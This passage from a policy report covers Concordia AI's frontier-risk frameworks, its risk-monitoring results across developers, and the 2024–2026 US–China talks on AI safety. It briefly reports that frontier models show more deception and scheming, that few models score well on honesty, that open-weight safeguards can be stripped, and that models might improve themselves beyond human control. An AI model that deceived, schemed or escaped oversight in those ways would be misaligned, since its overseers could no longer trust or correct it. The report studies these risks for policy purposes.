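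Beijing has so far tolerated open-weight releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials did not consider openly releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and notes that such models spread the use of Chinese technology worldwide. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* says the government may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. When China announced new AI export controls in the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI told its readers that the controls did not mean the end of open-weight releases. If that is right, Chinese developers will still have to make the decision that the framework describes.

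### Measuring the risk across companies

In November 2025 Concordia launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a public site that tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

In each area, Concordia uses standard tests to give a model two scores. The capability score reflects what the model knows and can do, such as exploiting a software flaw or correcting a laboratory procedure. The safety score reflects qualities such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists attempts to trick it into answering, and how honest it is. Concordia combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is high for a highly capable, poorly safeguarded model. The index is useful for comparing models, but it does not give the probability of a disaster. It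 can also rise when a model becomes more capable while its safeguards stay the same.

Concordia's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported the first results. The highest index on record had risen in all four areas over the previous year, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models contributed heavily to the rise because they were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. The best score on one test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year.

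The trends differed between companies:

| Model family | Developer's country | Change in Risk Index over the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude | United States | Low and stable in all four areas |
| Grok | United States | Sharp rise in loss of control |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax | China | Early rise, then a fall, in cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Hunyuan | China | Steep rise in biological risks |

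Only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models consistently scored above 80 on a test of 31 ways to get around safeguards. Nationality does not fully explain the results, since three Chinese model families improved over the period while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, got worse in the area that worries Tse most. Weak protection was common across the industry. On one set of dangerous biology questions, only 15% of all the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

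Concordia also found that open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall. This comparison overstates the safety of open-weight models, because refusal tests measure safeguards that are still in place. Under the standard of Concordia's later framework, testers should also measure how a model behaves after someone has removed its safeguards.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Companies can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests. Making a model honest about its own abilities and intentions is harder, and in the 2025 tests only four models scored above 80 for honesty.

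Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026 and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A year earlier, Shanghai AI Lab had found no model past the yellow line for cyberattacks. Part of the increase may come from new tests or a different scale in the new version, but the rise is consistent with what Z.AI, Anthropic and the government testers found in the same months.

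### Objections, and who has adopted the frameworks

Chinese law does not require developers to follow either framework, and Concordia cannot penalise a developer that ignores its own red line. American experience suggests that this matters, since leading American companies have weakened their earlier pledges to pause at such lines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Concordia can fairly reply that voluntary documents often come before binding ones, and that regulators will find it easier to adopt a procedure that companies have already tried. But unless regulators do so, a company under commercial pressure can move the line or reinterpret its test results.

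Z.AI has a conflict of interest because it publishes open-weight models and helped write the open-weight framework. The framework begins with a long account of the benefits of openness and says that the relevant question is often how to release a model "rather than whether to release at all". But Tse and colleagues also ask more of open-weight developers than of closed ones, call worst-case testing a necessary step, and admit that most current safeguards fail when a model is modified. They also took comments from outside researchers, including Stephen Casper, who has published widely on the weaknesses of open-weight safeguards. Z.AI's influence is easier to suspect in how much the framework leaves to developers, who decide for themselves how resilient society is and, unless they bring in an outside auditor, whether their models have passed.

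Leaving out loss of control is harder to defend. Tse and colleagues exclude it from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Developers can still use version 2.0, which covers it, and the open-weight framework keeps that version's red lines for it. But the open-weight framework's own arguments support including the risk. Tse and colleagues warn that even well-meant further training can weaken a model's safeguards, that developers cannot see how people use a downloaded model, and that nobody can recall it. All three problems would make a loss of control harder to notice and stop. For misuse, they set more cautious thresholds because release is irreversible. They do not explain why they require stronger evidence for loss of control, especially when Concordia's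 own monitoring had found no progress on it.

Developers have made little use of the frameworks so far. Shanghai AI Lab helped write the general framework and has used it in two rounds of risk analysis. Z.AI helped write the open-weight framework, but its staged release of GLM-5.3 began before that framework came out. DeepSeek paid Concordia for an assessment, but paying for one does not commit it to holding back a model that fails. There is no record of a developer stopping or postponing a release because a model crossed one of the frameworks' red lines.

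## The case for US–China talks on AI risks

A developer that follows Concordia's frameworks to the letter still cannot control what a competitor in another country releases. Tse therefore also wants the two governments to talk. His argument, from the TIME article and the Cognitive Revolution interview, has three premises:

1. Some dangers from frontier AI cross borders, so neither country can protect itself alone.
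2. China is concentrating on putting AI to economic use more than on a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.
3. In each country, the belief that the other ignores safety makes developers and officials hurry.

Tse concludes that limited talks about the most extreme risks would serve both countries, even while they compete over almost everything else.

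Few people dispute the first premise. Criminals anywhere can download a Chinese open-weight model that finds software flaws, and Chinese officials worry about American models. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, lists automated cyberattacks and AI-assisted design of biological threats as dangers that call for a coordinated response. The other two premises are more open to question.

### Is China racing for general AI?

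Tse's main evidence is AI Plus, a plan that China's central government released in August 2025. It covers six areas: scientific discovery, industry, consumer products, work, government services and international cooperation. He thinks science comes first because Beijing expects it to speed up everything else. The section on work emphasises AI that supports human labour without fully replacing it. Tse compares the government's intended role for AI to that of electricity or the internet, and points out that the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. He told Labenz that for China the real race "isn't about beating the US to AGI supremacy".

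He also finds that Chinese companies and policymakers talk much less than Americans about when AGI will arrive. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports hearing something similar from an AI expert at a leading Chinese university.

But a plan for spreading AI through the economy is weak evidence of developers' research goals. Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all named general AI as an aim. Tse told Labenz about the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which wants to build systems that can plan towards complex goals from very little data. He also described Chinese scientists who think that training AI in the physical world is the best route to powerful AI. These researchers disagree with American companies more about how to build such AI than about whether to build it.

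Labenz also cited China's recent refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips as evidence that it was not in an all-out race, since he thought a country in such a race would take every chip it could get. Tse's explanation weakens that inference. He said Chinese regulators feared that the chips contained back doors for tracking them or shutting them down, and that the industry had gained confidence in Huawei's alternatives. A country preparing for a long technological contest might refuse the chips for the same reasons. A year later, Graylin's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese labs had adapted to the shortage of computing power but still wanted more high-end chips.

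Tse is probably right about the government's economic priorities in 2025, but the plan does not show that China's leading developers have settled for less than general AI. His case for talks can hold even if they have not. If Chinese companies were racing as hard as American ones, both governments would have more reason to want a warning when something went wrong. The developers' aims matter more for predicting whether China would match American restraint.

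### How suspicion feeds the race

American suspicion of China affects policy. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the grounds that doing so would help China catch up.

Tse sees less "fear and paranoia" in China about American AI. He attributes Chinese resentment mainly to American export controls on chips, which Chinese people in the industry regard as an attempt to hold their country back. He argues that the controls also deprive ordinary people of useful services such as medical diagnosis, and calls them perhaps one of the most significant obstacles to cooperation. Graylin found in 2026 that export controls and the blacklisting of companies had become China's main grievance, ahead of tariffs.

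By Tse's account, the Americans in 2025 feared losing a race, while the Chinese resented an attempt to stop them from competing. Chinese fear of American models has since grown. When the two governments agreed to resume talks in May 2026, Concordia AI published the views of several Chinese experts, including Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. She argued that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails.

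Labenz raised the usual American objection with Tse. He said many current and former officials believe that nobody can trust the Chinese Communist Party, whatever it does at home, and that it must be pursuing superintelligence in secret. Tse replied that private companies build the best models in both countries, that China's best models are mostly open, and that many of the top researchers know one another. Labenz found this only partly convincing. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model after its release, but they cannot see what a company in either country is training in its data centre.

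### Red lines, shared tests and emergency plans

In TIME, Tse called for technical trust-building and a coordinated response to incidents. He gave Labenz a fuller proposal in three parts.

The leading AI powers would first agree on international red lines, such as not developing models that help to spread weapons of mass destruction or that copy or improve themselves beyond human understanding and control. Governments and companies would then test models continually for early signs of such behaviour and share the most relevant results under common protocols. Finally, they would agree in advance how to respond to a warning sign, for instance by adding safeguards or requiring human oversight, and have a plan ready for a crisis.

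Tse also wants a global framework for managing frontier risks. He compares it to aviation, where a passenger flying from Singapore to China relies on the same safety standards as one flying from Europe to the United States. He notes that the framework Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Lab already resembles those of leading American companies and the European Union's code of practice. Comparable frameworks would make shared test results more useful, because an American official could tell what a Chinese developer meant by a yellow-line result.

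Labenz asked him about a rival proposal from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Tse welcomed its rejection of dominance by one superpower but made two objections. First, nuclear deterrence works partly because nobody can hide a missile launch, but no visible event marks the start of a dangerous push for superintelligence. Second, a country that endorsed the strategy would be declaring itself ready to destroy some of its rival's most valuable infrastructure, which could start a war.

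The first objection also applies to Tse's own red lines. A foreign government would find it no easier to detect a model improving itself inside a company's data centre than to detect a bid for dominance. His plan avoids the threat of attack, but it depends heavily on companies and governments reporting their test results honestly, and he did not explain how anyone would check them.

### Summits and unofficial dialogues

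Tse regards the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 as a landmark. He handed out Concordia's first report there, and recalls ministers from 28 countries, including the United States and China, signing a declaration. The governments also agreed to nominate experts for an independent scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, later led. Tse likens that report to the climate assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Henshall (2023) also thought China's presence was important, in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, but noted that its cooperation with the United States remained in question.

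The Paris summit of February 2025, where CnAISDA was launched, did less to bring the two countries together. China signed the closing statement, but the United States declined to.

Tse sees Singapore as a good meeting place because it is neutral, hosts offices of American and Chinese companies, and runs an AI safety institute. More than 100 experts drew up a shared list of research priorities through the Singapore Conference on AI, including work on loss of control. Concordia has an office in Singapore and published a report on AI safety there.

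Concordia also holds forums at major Chinese conferences, and Tse encourages foreigners to attend WAIC for its discussions of governance as well as its technology. He said Chinese organisers put a lot of time and money into bringing foreign experts over. He feels "pretty mainstream" in China as an advocate of cooperation. Labenz had the impression that Americans doing similar work feel they are in a minority.

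Track 2 dialogues, and the Track 1.5 dialogues that some officials also attend, are less public. Concordia has published a survey of such dialogues between China and Western countries. Tse's model is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. He thinks such meetings build trust and help participants bring better policy ideas to their governments. They can also address technical questions better suited to experts than diplomats, such as how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, agreed that frontier models were showing more deception and scheming.

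Labenz, who had reviewed AI safety charities that summer, said he found it very hard to tell whether work of this kind achieves anything. Tse suggested looking for joint statements and for discussion of important subjects that nobody had raised before. He gave the example of a dialogue on crisis preparedness that Concordia had recently run. One scenario was a large AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and he said the policymakers present were surprised that it could happen within a few years. Their surprise is a reasonable sign that the participants learned something, but much weaker evidence that any government changed its policy.

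### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

When Tse wrote in TIME, American and Chinese officials had held one meeting on AI risks, in May 2024. That September, both sides hinted at a second round "at an appropriate time", but none took place under the Biden administration. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Tse told Labenz that this would have seemed surprising a few years earlier, though the agreement was very general and officials still had to work out how to apply it.

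The United States then left China out of a San Francisco meeting of AI safety institutes. After Trump returned to office, most negotiations about AI concerned chips, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Think tanks, experts and companies from the two countries kept talking. Mythos is the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in the spring of 2026.

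In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new round of AI safety talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed the subject in New York on 20 September. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

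Four days later Xi visited the White House and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. The two governments still announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two texts probably cover the same systems, since Trump uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

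On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later it was still unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel, or what would happen next.

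Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump named superintelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with energy and farm products. But at the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*).

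The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting contains the general principle of human control but no military agreement. Neither government has explained how the commitment would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks due in November.

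The incident channel comes closest to what Tse proposed. Bessent's agenda includes model testing, but the governments have announced no arrangement for sharing results and no red lines for what a frontier model may do. There is no evidence that Tse or Concordia brought the channel about. Others wanted something similar, including the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.

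### Cover for a rival, and promises nobody can check

Opponents of talks can argue that Chinese officials could cite the dialogue as proof of responsible behaviour while asking little of their own developers. The officials could also use it to press for access to chips. Tse's remarks lend some support to this second worry, because he describes US export controls on chips as an obstacle to managing shared risks.

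The Jewish World Review column argued for keeping talks on existential risk separate from the economic contest so that neither side could use them as leverage. The two governments have instead held their AI dialogue within the trade consultations. Even so, the September talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American curbs on AI chips were already straining relations by the end of the Shenzhen summit. Washington does not seem to have eased chip controls in exchange for the dialogue so far. A more likely problem is that a trade dispute will interrupt the talks.

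Verification is a harder problem. Neither the nuclear agreement nor the military one has a public means of checking compliance. The incident channel requires a government to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a model, perhaps when the admission would be most embarrassing. The government could instead stay silent or send false reassurances.

Supporters answer that talks can be useful without trust. According to the Jewish World Review column, each country need only see enough of the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Former American officials told Chow (2026), for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But each side will choose what to show, so this insight could also mislead.

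Some exchanges need less verification than others. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. Such tests are still immature in both countries. If a Chinese laboratory describes a better test, American researchers can check whether it works on their own models without relying on any claims about Chinese ones.

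### Progress without a treaty

In a separate analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) accepts that the most important decisions will be made "within the two countries, not between them", and that national and political self-interest will guide them. This seriously limits what Tse's proposals can achieve. An incident channel cannot make DeepSeek test a model for loss of control or make an American company delay a release. Carnegie still supports engagement because it can make systems in both countries safer and let each country know more about the other's precautions.

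Safety practices can also spread without a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites CnAISDA as an example of a different political system adopting ideas from abroad. ITIF argues that the United States and China can cooperate on research, incident reporting and red-team tests even if their laws differ, much as the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety. This approach may suit Beijing too. Cai wants reciprocal exchanges on high-risk subjects and says China would refuse to be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defined.

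Parallel efforts of this kind only help if each country does its part. Binding rules on frontier risks have advanced slowly in China, and Trump opposes strong regulation in the US. Some proposals go beyond parallel efforts. For example, the Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define the security threats that would oblige them to slow frontier development. China's foreign ministry has dismissed a slowdown and Trump has resisted one, so such an agreement looks unlikely soon.

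Tse prefers smaller steps. When Labenz suggested a joint research centre on a Pacific island, Tse liked the idea of an international safety laboratory, but said the world probably needed "sensible, pragmatic ideas" more. He said governments too often had not done even the most obvious things.
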